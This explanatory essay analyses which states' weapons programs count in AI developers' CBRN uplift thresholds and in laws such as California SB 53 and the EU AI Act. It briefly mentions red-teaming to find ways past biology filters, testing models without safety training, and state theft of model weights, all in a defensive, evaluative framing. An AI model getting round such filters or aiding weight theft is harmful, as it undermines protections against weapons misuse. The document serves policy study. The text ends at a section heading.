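# Which states' weapons programs count in AI uplift thresholds

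## What is an uplift threshold, and where do states enter it?

Companies that build large AI models, and some of the governments that oversee them, try to decide in advance how dangerous a model would have to be before it needs stronger protections. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, they mostly express the danger as uplift, which is the ability a model adds to what someone could do without it. When a model crosses a set level, called a capability threshold, the developer has to strengthen the protections or make a new case that the risk is acceptable. Because uplift depends on who is using the model, a threshold also needs an assumed user, called the reference actor. This may be a student with one chemistry course, a team of professional scientists or a government weapons program.

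Weapons thresholds use "uplift" in a narrow safety sense. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers most often use the word neutrally, for any change in human performance that comes from access to AI, and confusing the two senses leaves readers unsure whether a study measured a benefit or a harm.

### From test to trigger

For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set uplift thresholds for itself in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which it has since rewritten. The lower weapons threshold concerned people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The company compared what they could achieve with full access to the model against a baseline of what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that they had funding, up to a year to work,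 and no specialized expertise at the start. Testers used versions of the model without safety training, because a thief or a persistent user might get around that training.

Anthropic could keep its ordinary protections in place only if it could show that a model stayed well below the threshold. Otherwise, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and adopt stronger defenses against misuse and theft.

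Not every developer's threshold includes a comparison. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that, for cybersecurity, Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI describes what the model can do and specifies no baseline.

### Why the user and the baseline come first

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a written test marked out of 100 and a rule that a gain of ten points triggers protections. Undergraduates average 20 with a search engine and 45 with the model, so their gain of 25 points triggers the protections. People with doctorates average 85 with the search engine and 88 with the model, and their gain of three points does not. The search engine then starts to put AI-written answers at the top of its results, and undergraduates reach 38 without the model. Their gain shrinks to seven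 points, which no longer triggers the protections, even though the model is the same. A developer who picks the users and the baseline after seeing the scores can therefore choose the result.

Search engines have changed in this way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that parts of the internet already look different from the internet of 2023, and that researchers may have to keep their control group away from certain search engines and websites. Anthropic fixed its baseline at 2023 and conceded in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice. The alternative is to compare each model with whatever the public can use at the time. That is easier to test, but the baseline rises with every company's releases, so a long series of small improvements might never cross the threshold.

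Developers are often vague about the user too. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the published policies of twelve developers and found undefined labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced". Two laboratories can appear to measure the same risk while each is, in Zhang's phrase, "measuring a delta against a different zero". As a remedy, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes dropping the label "uplift study" and naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the baseline.

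### Why most studies test novices

The largest uplift experiments mostly recruit people without expertise. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm when one does. AI's contribution is this product with the model minus the same product without it, added up over all the kinds of attack. A great many people have a basic science education and hardly any of them could build a weapon of this sort, so a model that raised their chances even slightly could add a lot. Anthropic gave much the same ground for its lower threshold. A government program differs in every term of the formula. There are few such programs, each presumably has a better chance to begin with, and a model's effect would probably show up as months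 saved or as a more harmful weapon. Anterola and colleagues fill in the formula only for cyberattacks. For biology they judge the evidence too thin to support a number, so the argument gives a direction but no size.

Governments can restrain nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but biological threats start from things that occur in nature, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out. Laboratory skill is one of the main barriers that stop novices, and a model that taught it would lower that barrier.

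*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) turned "non-expert" into a rule for admitting participants. Most of the team worked at Amazon, whose own threshold is a model that would let a "non-subject matter expert" reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. For the chemical, biological and radiological parts, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant subject, and could have at most an unfinished undergraduate major or minor, or equivalent experience. Anatomy and nutrition did not count as biology. The nuclear part had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. The team invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and had 527 usable participants in the end.

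Each participant wrote a plan as a lone attacker with $7,500 or, in the nuclear part, a smuggler with $75,000. Some had only an ordinary search engine, some had the model from the start, and others planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Specialists marked the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model. The team would call uplift "material" only if the gain on some measure was statistically significant at the 5% level and was at least a tenth of that measure's range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had criticized Amazon's policy for leaving "material" undefined.

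Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added protective training and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Yet the specialists had rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four domains, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Expert-level instruction can evidently fail to give material uplift over a search engine, so a threshold without a baseline does not measure uplift.

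No one tested the plans in a laboratory, and laboratory results can differ a good deal from results on paper. In a trial that Zhang describes, novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with web search. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier trial of 153 novices in a working laboratory, where researchers found no significant gain on their main measure.

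Gupta and colleagues' choice of whom to exclude matters more for the question of states. They excluded people with no technical training because such people could not act on the model's guidance. They excluded people with medium or high skill for two reasons. The first is that experts could already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect. This is unconvincing, because comparing experts with the model to experts without it subtracts the skill both groups already have. If anything, experts near the top of the scale would show too small a gain. The second reason is better: most safety policies are meant to catch models that newly enable people who posed no credible threat before. That policy choice is defensible, but it means we can't infer anything about a government laboratory from a result of "no material uplift" in such a study, because the study excluded everyone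 who might work in one.

The nuclear part of the study shows how much the two questions differ. Participants planned how to acquire and smuggle fissile material, but they never planned a weapon. A government with its own reactors or enrichment plants does not need to smuggle material. It might want help with weapon design, which nobody in the study attempted.

### User, thief, customer

A state can also be the reference actor, the user whose gain from a model the developer measures. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher weapons threshold for models that would substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs". Zhang recounts that in February 2026 the company acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could assist such programs.

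A state can also steal a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, and run the model without the developer's protections. RAND, an American research organization, sorts potential attackers into five levels, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions. A country's place on that scale depends on its hacking ability, so a country with no biological weapons program can still rank high. Conversely, in a passage that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind expects that actors with low to medium resources would gain the most help with CBRN weapons but are unlikely to be much of a threat to its weights.

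The roles are connected in one case. Anthropic excluded state hackers who specifically target the company from the security standard for its lower threshold, reasoning that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The estimate of how much a model would help states therefore also determines how hard the developer works to keep it from them.

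A state can also be a developer's customer or regulator. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" whenever a model needed more than the basic protections, and it provided for trusted users who might receive a version with reduced safeguards. It planned to vet these users for their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended work. The United States has its own nuclear weapons program. If a developer measures help to state programs as a danger, it has to explain how it regards help to a program run by the government it reports or sells to. Theft by a state doesn't raise this problem, since every developer wants to keep thieves out, whichever state they work for. Which states count is a question about the user whose uplift is measured, and it is hard to answer because a state can also be a customer.

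### A unit of measurement or a country

Even when the state is clearly the user, "state program" can either be a unit of measurement, meaning a certain number of people, amount of money and level of skill, or refer to actual countries.

Zhang proposes a scale that describes an attacker by technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time, each in four or five tiers, without reference to identity or affiliation. A developer could use it to describe a government laboratory without naming the government. But Zhang drew the organizational tiers largely from research on terrorist groups, and the top tiers for organization, money and time begin at 100 members, $10 million and six months. Nearly any national weapons program would fall in the top tier for all three, so the scale would hardly separate moderately resourced programs from very well-resourced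 ones.

Anthropic also had a working definition for its phrase, which was a model that would bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The state program is the level that the users reach, and the users are junior scientists who could be working for anyone, not necessarily a state. The definition covers only biology, though the threshold was also meant for nuclear weapons.

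A pure measure also leaves out the governance regime around an actor, which many people would want to include. Zhang cites a joint analysis by researchers from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, who argue that the risk of misuse depends on this regime as well as on the actor's skills and infrastructure. Skills and infrastructure can be placed on a scale, but a governance regime, with its laws, inspectors and treaties, belongs to a particular country.

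France, India and North Korea all have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes France's, while India never joined the treaty. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the US State Department's view that North Korea also has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons program. If "moderately resourced state program" is a measure, it sorts these countries by staff, budget and skill, and it might exclude France merely because French weapons designers have too much money to count as moderately resourced. If the phrase refers to particular countries, it needs a list, and Anthropic's policy had none. The policy therefore left unclear whether a model that substantially helped French warhead designers had crossed the threshold, and whether the answer would be the same for Indian or North Korean designers.

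## Which states do AI developers' thresholds refer to?

Anthropic has not named a country in any weapons threshold since March 2025. For eleven months, one threshold referred to countries with "moderately resourced state programs", but the company then rewrote it to refer to teams of experts instead. Amazon and Google DeepMind describe the user by skill or resources. It is often unclear whether such wording covers a government laboratory, and the answer affects what a developer has to test and whom it has to guard against.

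### The state program threshold of 2025

Anthropic grouped its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is the level for models that could help people with a basic technical background, and Anthropic designed it to stop misuse and theft by attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic added the state program threshold in Version 2.1 of its policy, on March 31, 2025, saying it wanted to clarify which capabilities would need protections beyond ASL-3. It did not explain why it chose state programs, or why it chose moderately resourced ones.

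Anthropic assumed that such a program already had expert teams, and gave three examples of how a model might help: designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Acceleration is the broadest of these. If a government already makes a chemical agent and a model helps it do so much faster, its program has received the kind of uplift the threshold described.

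The working definition was narrower and described junior biologists approaching the level of a world-class, state-backed team. A state therefore appears in the threshold twice, as the moderately resourced program that gains and as the world-class team that sets the standard. The definition could not count any help to a program that was already world-class, because such a program had no higher level to reach. This exempted the strongest programs, though Anthropic probably didn't intend it to. The main wording has much the same effect because it is limited to moderately resourced programs.

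Anthropic expected a model over this threshold to need ASL-4 protections, which it promised to define later. It described ASL-4 security, in connection with a threshold for automated AI research, as protection against theft by state-level adversaries, but left the rest of ASL-4 largely undefined. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a friendly government's laboratory would have faced the same restrictions as a hostile one.

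### Why the wording changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced the earlier reference to a state program with "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)". The new wording still refers to moderate resources and experts but no longer mentions a state.

In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic gave three main reasons for restructuring the whole policy. First, thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than the company expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the protections it had imagined for the most capable models, including robustness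 against misuse by state-level actors, would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. The post cites RAND's judgment that security against the most capable cyber institutions is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Only the last reason concerns states, and it is about how hard they are to stop. Anthropic did not argue in the post that state programs had become less dangerous, or that the old phrase was unfair to some countries. The company also changed the status of the thresholds, which in 2025 triggered required protections. Version 3.0 lists them in a table with one column for what Anthropic plans to do itself and another for what it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit to".

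On paper, the new threshold covers more kinds of user, since an expert-backed team may work for a government, a company or a terrorist group. But it covers fewer kinds of weapon, only chemical or biological ones with the potential for damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The 2025 wording would have covered the government in the example above, which uses a model to speed up production of a familiar chemical agent, but the February 2026 wording almost certainly would not.

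The difference mattered immediately for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model could help state programs. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month under the new policy, Anthropic judged that the model could not yet give uplift to "already well-resourced actors" in producing novel chemical and biological weapons. It rated that risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

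The two statements can both be true. Failing to rule something out is a weaker claim than believing it, and helping a state program is a lower threshold than helping with a novel weapon worse than a pandemic. But because Anthropic had changed the question, a reader who compares only the conclusions might think that the model had become safer within a few weeks.

### The missing specialist

Anthropic rewrote the threshold again in Version 3.3, effective May 26, 2026. In the change note, Anthropic gives the reason as "to better track the threat model of concern" and does not mention states. The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists five changes, none of them to the weapons thresholds, so it keeps the May wording.

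That wording concerns models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. In practice, a well-resourced team could use the model to get from the design of an agent to its deployment, where it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes fill in the terms:

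- The team might be "a program with millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from top international universities.
- The small number of specialists means, for example, hundreds.
- "Otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapons are those that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, where Version 3.0 had required damage far beyond it.

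A state program can easily be such a team. Suppose one government has the money and the young scientists but cannot attract a leading specialist, while another employs several. The first gains the specialist expertise it lacked, which is what the threshold measures. The second already had that expertise, but it may still save a good deal of work, perhaps months. As in 2025, the threshold counts help to a program that is catching up and can miss help to one that is already ahead.

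The protections would still apply to the second government. The threshold depends on what the model can do, so once some realistic team could use it in this way, the model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic's planned protections apply to its use in general. The omission would matter only for a model that helped experienced weapons designers and did little for anyone else. The 2025 wording might have covered such a model if the designers worked for a moderately resourced state, but the present wording probably would not.

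In its footnote on the team, Anthropic says it means teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". The policy doesn't define "threat actor". In computer security the term covers both criminals and foreign intelligence services, so it doesn't exclude states. But applying it requires deciding who is a threat, and people in Washington, Beijing and New Delhi would name different actors.

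### What became of nuclear weapons

Both of Anthropic's weapons thresholds of 2025 covered nuclear and radiological weapons, but the weapons thresholds in Versions 3.0 and 3.4 do not. Anthropic does not mention the removal in the change notes or give a reason for it in the post about the rewrite. *Risk Report* follows the new list, with two categories for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. Anthropic calls these a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks and notes that it deals with other concerns through its other rules and research. The absence of nuclear weapons from the table is therefore no evidence that Anthropic permits help with them or has stopped testing for it.

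Nuclear weapons may already have become secondary by the time of the post. In it, Anthropic describes its ASL-3 rules against misuse as "primarily about" chemical and biological weapons, although the rules formally covered all four kinds of weapon.

Removing nuclear weapons took away the hardest cases for a threshold that refers to states. When nuclear weapons were included, Anthropic had to explain whether helping French warhead designers counted. No weapons threshold in the current table raises that question. It could still come up under the threshold for automated research, because Anthropic lists "weapons development" as one of the fields covered and doesn't limit it to chemical and biological weapons.

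### Where states remain in the current policy

The automated research threshold concerns AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. In *Risk Report*, Anthropic refers to the balance of power "both within and between nations".

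A balance of power is a relation between states, so this wording covers both strong and weak programs. A model would disrupt the balance if it let a leading nuclear power pull further ahead or let a rival catch up. Neither outcome is better than the other under this wording, although a reader who dislikes the present balance might object to using it as the baseline.

The clause currently has little practical effect on weapons work. Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now, because its models are strongest there, progress is easier to assess, and faster AI research could lead to the other dangers. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. A model could transform the work of a weapons laboratory without meeting either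 condition.

Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. Top-tier states include those with the most capable programs, which the phrase "moderately resourced" had left out. The clause does not exempt any government, including that of the United States.

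But it belongs to the industry-wide column, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally. It also depends on the likelihood of harm, while the 2025 threshold depended on the ability to develop weapons. A government with a better warhead can do more damage, but supporters and critics of nuclear deterrence have long disagreed about whether it is more likely to do so, and the policy does not settle that question.

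States also matter as potential thieves of model weights. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, adjusted to the strongest plausible threat actors outside "a credible governance regime", meaning one that enforces Anthropic's recommendations on AI safety. For automated research, Anthropic adds that members of such a regime need not count as threats to each other's model weights. Membership doesn't depend on whether a state has a weapons program, legal or otherwise, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal could belong while a country with no weapons program could be outside. Whether such a test can be neutral between states is a separate dispute.

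Other documents describe states as attackers who might get around a model's protections. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological filters that would do at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. The company hoped this would eventually help it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors" with large teams working against its filters. It completed the goal on October 6, 2026. This is evidence of progress relative to outside testers, but only indirect evidence of how the company would fare against a government with a large staff.

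### State programs as a reason for protections

Anthropic returned to state weapons programs more directly in August 2026, in a post about Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment for the view that several state actors probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. It adds that access to the raw capabilities of leading models could accelerate those programs. This is close to what the 2025 threshold described, but Anthropic had rewritten the current threshold less than three months earlier without mentioning states.

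The post does not name the states. Anthropic relies on the intelligence community, and so adopts that community's view of which programs exist. This is about as close as Anthropic comes to giving a list. The assessment surveys threats to the United States, so it is unlikely to include a judgment on American programs or those of close allies.

Anthropic's protections apply regardless of any list of states. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests and answers for harmful or dual-use biology and send such requests to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. In August it narrowed the filter, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

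One of Anthropic's arguments for this breadth is that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A content filter blocks weapons scientists in any country, but it also blocks many vaccine researchers. The trusted access that Anthropic is developing for professional biologists would then distinguish between users.

### Other developers

Anthropic used the word "state" in a threshold, but the undefined labels that Zhang collected from other policies describe actors' ability and resources. Amazon's threshold refers to a "non-subject matter expert", which excludes any competent state program because professional weapons scientists are subject matter experts. Google DeepMind expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most. These might include some poorer governments, but the passage that Zhang quotes does not single them out.

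| Developer and date | Whose gain counts | Weapons | States in this wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower threshold, March and May 2025 | People with a basic technical background | All four CBRN kinds | None |
| Anthropic, higher threshold, March and May 2025 | "Moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | All four, with a working definition for biology only | A class of states, none named or exempted |
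| Anthropic, novel weapons, February 2026 | "Threat actors", such as moderately resourced expert-backed teams | Chemical and biological | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, May and July 2026 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Chemical and biological | None |
| Amazon, by 2025 | A "non-subject matter expert" | All four | None |
| Google DeepMind, as quoted in 2026 | Actors with low to medium resources, expected to gain most | All four | None |

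In 2026, Anthropic also kept a threshold for users with a basic technical background, but narrowed it to chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

### What silence about states can mean

A threshold that does not mention states may cover all of them, because a phrase such as "a well-resourced team" also describes a government's team. On this reading, the developer has to count gains to American, Chinese and North Korean laboratories in the same way, and would need an explicit exception to leave any of them out.

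A developer may also leave states out of its threshold because it was not thinking about them at all. This is the easiest way to read Amazon's wording. Any protections that Amazon applies to everyone once a model helps novices too much would also apply to a government laboratory, but only incidentally. A later model that helped weapons scientists a great deal but did not help novices would not meet Amazon's threshold.

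I think Anthropic's current threshold fits the first reading better than the second, because its example of a team is a "program" with millions of dollars and because the company used state programs to justify its biology filters in August. The evidence is not conclusive, though. The footnote about realistic threat actors could exclude governments that Anthropic regards as no threat, and the company has not ruled this out.

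The two readings have different consequences when a government is the customer. If Anthropic's thresholds cover every state, then lifting the filters for a government weapons laboratory, as for any other trusted user, creates the uplift the thresholds measure, and the company would have to justify it as an exception. If they cover only states that pose a threat, the same decision is ordinary customer vetting.

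## How do AI laws and international statements treat state weapons programs?

Governments have been more reluctant to write about state weapons programs than Anthropic was in 2025. In 2024, 27 countries and the European Union described dangerous AI help with weapons but mentioned only help to non-state actors. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that count help to anyone, but all three exempt lawful activity by the United States government. EU law excludes purely military uses by any country.

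### The non-state actor

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognized that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds for severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The statement creates no legal duty, but it focused that work on non-state actors, which excludes government laboratories. Ten months later, Anthropic went further by introducing a threshold for state programs.

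The phrase "non-state actor" comes from arms control. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members. The resolution bars states from supporting non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to adopt and enforce laws against such attempts. It is much weaker on states' own weapons. In the preamble, the Council only encourages members to implement the disarmament treaties they have joined.

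The UN Security Council defined a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition therefore depends on what people are doing and for whom, not on who employs them. A scientist at a government weapons laboratory acts under state authority when doing her job, but becomes a non-state actor if she sells designs privately. A trading company that buys equipment on a government's orders acts for the state, even though it looks private. An AI developer who sees only a user's questions would struggle to tell these cases apart.

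The definition also does not make clear which law determines what is "lawful". A biological weapons program may follow its government's orders and still break a treaty that government has joined.

The Seoul ministers cited the resolution, along with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. They referred to the same type of actor as the resolution, but their paragraph on weapons does not mention nuclear weapons, which the resolution covers.

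### Why governments can agree on non-state actors

A rule against non-state actors does not require any government to give up a weapon. This mattered a great deal for Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, because the Security Council's five permanent members can each veto a resolution and are also the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. A resolution on state programs would have needed either their consent to limits on their own arsenals or an open exemption for them. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by a disarmament advocacy group, describes how an American draft circulated among the five for months before the ten elected members or the public saw it. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how a broader initiative against proliferation became a narrower code of conduct that the five could agree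 on.

Agreement was still hard to reach. Reaching Critical Will notes that over a third of UN members took part in an open debate six days before the vote.

The Seoul signatories would have faced the same difficulty over nuclear weapons, because a sentence about help to nuclear weapons programs in general would have covered several signatories' own laboratories. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and India signed and have nuclear weapons, and Israel, which also signed, is widely believed to have them. China and Russia did not sign.

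But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ministers wrote only about chemical and biological weapons, and no signatory openly runs a program for either. They could have written "any actor" and apparently given up little. One likely reason they didn't is that mentioning state programs raises the question of which states have them. Governments disagree about that, partly because defensive research can look like weapons work. Another likely reason is that the signatories have different treaty obligations. Israel, for example, has signed but not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and has not joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The ministers affirmed that they would act consistently with international law "in accordance with each state's obligations", which let each of them sign without taking on new obligations.

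### California counts every user but exempts one government

*California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" by the harm and does not specify who uses the model. Developers of the largest models have duties concerning this risk, and those with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. For weapons, the incident must involve a model that gave "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a CBRN weapon.

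A foreign government's weapons program counts because this wording doesn't limit the user to novices, terrorists or non-state actors. The word "storage" probably extends the definition to a government that steals the model's weights.

However, the definition depends on deaths and damage, so help with a weapon that nobody is likely to use may not count. If a model helped French warhead designers, the developer would have to judge whether an incident had become foreseeable, through war or accident, which Anthropic's 2025 threshold did not require.

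The definition excludes risks from information that the public can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This exclusion works rather like the baseline in an uplift test. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which is its only reference to a government.

Suppose an American nuclear weapons laboratory and a British one use the same model for the same design work. Under California's law, the developer can leave any risk from the American laboratory's lawful work out of its assessment, but it must count a foreseeable risk from the British laboratory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes both countries as nuclear-weapon states, so California's exemption does not follow the treaty's categories.

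The exemption covers only "lawful" activities, so the developer could not ignore the risk from a secret American biological weapons program, which would break federal law. It is less clear whether the exemption covers the contractors who run the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratories for the federal government, because the definition does not specify whether their work is an activity "of" that government.

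Legislators added the exemption to SB 53 by amendment, according to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. They may have had constitutional limits in mind, since a US state has little power to regulate federal operations. But SB 53 imposes duties on developers, not federal agencies. So legislators could have tried to require companies to assess the harm their models might contribute to through federal use, although a court might have objected.

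The exemption reduces what a developer has to assess and disclose. It does not authorize weapons work, and a company can still count help to American laboratories, because SB 53 leaves large developers to define their own thresholds. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so one that removed state programs would probably have to explain why. It may redact published documents to protect US national security, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows. An outsider might therefore learn that a developer had withheld something about government use, but not what it was.

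### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied both the definition and the exemption. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* originally had its own definition, but the amended act replaced it with California's, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the law's effective date.

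The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, identifies Illinois as the third state to adopt the same core template.

From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with their duties under the act. Those duties rest on the same definition of catastrophic risk, so the auditor doesn't have to ask about lawful federal weapons work.

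Under the New York and Illinois laws, only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and the definition of a person lists individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". A government agency that trained its own model, such as a foreign weapons ministry, would apparently have no duties under either law. The definition does not change whose use of a model counts, so a company still has to consider the risk if a foreign weapons ministry uses its model.

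### The same definition in a federal law

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) is a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government. In a footnote, it recommends a definition of catastrophic risk "in line with" the one in SB 53. It does not discuss the exemption for federal activity in SB 53's definition.

The exemption would be harder to justify in a federal law. California has limited power over federal agencies, but Congress created them and can regulate them. If Congress copied the exemption, it would be choosing to exclude the federal government's lawful weapons work from the risks developers must assess. Under Anthropic's proposal, a federal agency would oversee those developers.

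The exemption's effect would depend on which weapons are covered. Anthropic wants developers' obligations to concentrate on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems and automated research. That list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the SB 53 definition includes. The nuclear arsenal is the clearest example of a lawful American weapons program, so if nuclear weapons were not covered, the exemption would matter mainly for defensive biological research.

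Anthropic mentions foreign programs in the part of its proposal about preparing society for attacks. It asks for more intelligence and law enforcement resources for "deterring and attributing state-level bioweapons activity", and for channels through which governments and AI developers can exchange intelligence on CBRN threats. These channels would probably make American agencies an important source of developers' views about which foreign programs are dangerous.

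Anthropic invites other countries to adapt the proposals. If France copied the SB 53 definition but exempted its own government instead of the American one, French law would exempt French warhead designers and count American ones. Both countries would follow the same rule, but a company operating in both would have to count each government's weapons work under the other country's law.

### The European Union exempts a kind of use

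The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that an organization of any type sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". In the preamble, EU legislators justified this on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that public international law is a better framework for military AI. The exclusion names no country and, unlike California's, does not depend on whether the activity is lawful, so as worded it treats French, American and Russian weapons laboratories alike.

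The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A general-purpose model that a company offers to the public is not exclusively military, even if a defense ministry is a customer. If the model is among the most capable, the company must still assess the serious risks the model could create across society, which the Act calls systemic risks.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that describes how companies can meet these duties. One risk it covers is that a model could enable CBRN attacks or accidents by significantly lowering the barriers for "malicious actors", or by significantly increasing the impact that someone can achieve with such weapons or materials.

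The part about impact could cover help to an advanced state program, which Anthropic's thresholds tend to miss. The part about malicious actors is less clear because the Code does not list which governments have malicious intentions. One company might regard North Korea's program as malicious and France's as legitimate deterrence, while another might regard both as malicious. Accidents do not require malice, so a company following the Code should also consider whether its model makes an accidental release more likely at a friendly government's laboratory.

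### A red line for all actors

In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed a broader limit at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao were among those who signed the group's statement. One of its red lines was that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The same red line covers violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

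"Actors" here includes governments as well as terrorists. Nuclear weapons are weapons of mass destruction, so substantial help to American or Chinese warhead designers would cross the line just as help to a terrorist group would. The reference to the conventions makes it even clearer that the scientists meant to include states, because only states can join these treaties or, strictly speaking, violate them.

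The scientists were freer to write this than the ministers in Seoul because they signed as individuals and did not have to defend a national arsenal. For the same reason, their statement binds no one. If American and Chinese companies followed it literally, they would have to refuse their own governments' weapons designers any substantial help, which neither government seems likely to accept. The two conventions the scientists cited set the same prohibitions for every member. They avoided one distinction between states by leaving out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has one set of rules for five nuclear-weapon states and another for all other members.

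## Which weapons programs do the treaties allow?

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons allow none of their members a weapons program. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids nuclear weapons to almost all its members, but sets no date by which the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China must give theirs up. A developer that counted only help to illegal programs would therefore treat France and Germany alike for nerve agents but differently for nuclear warheads.

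### Five countries and a date

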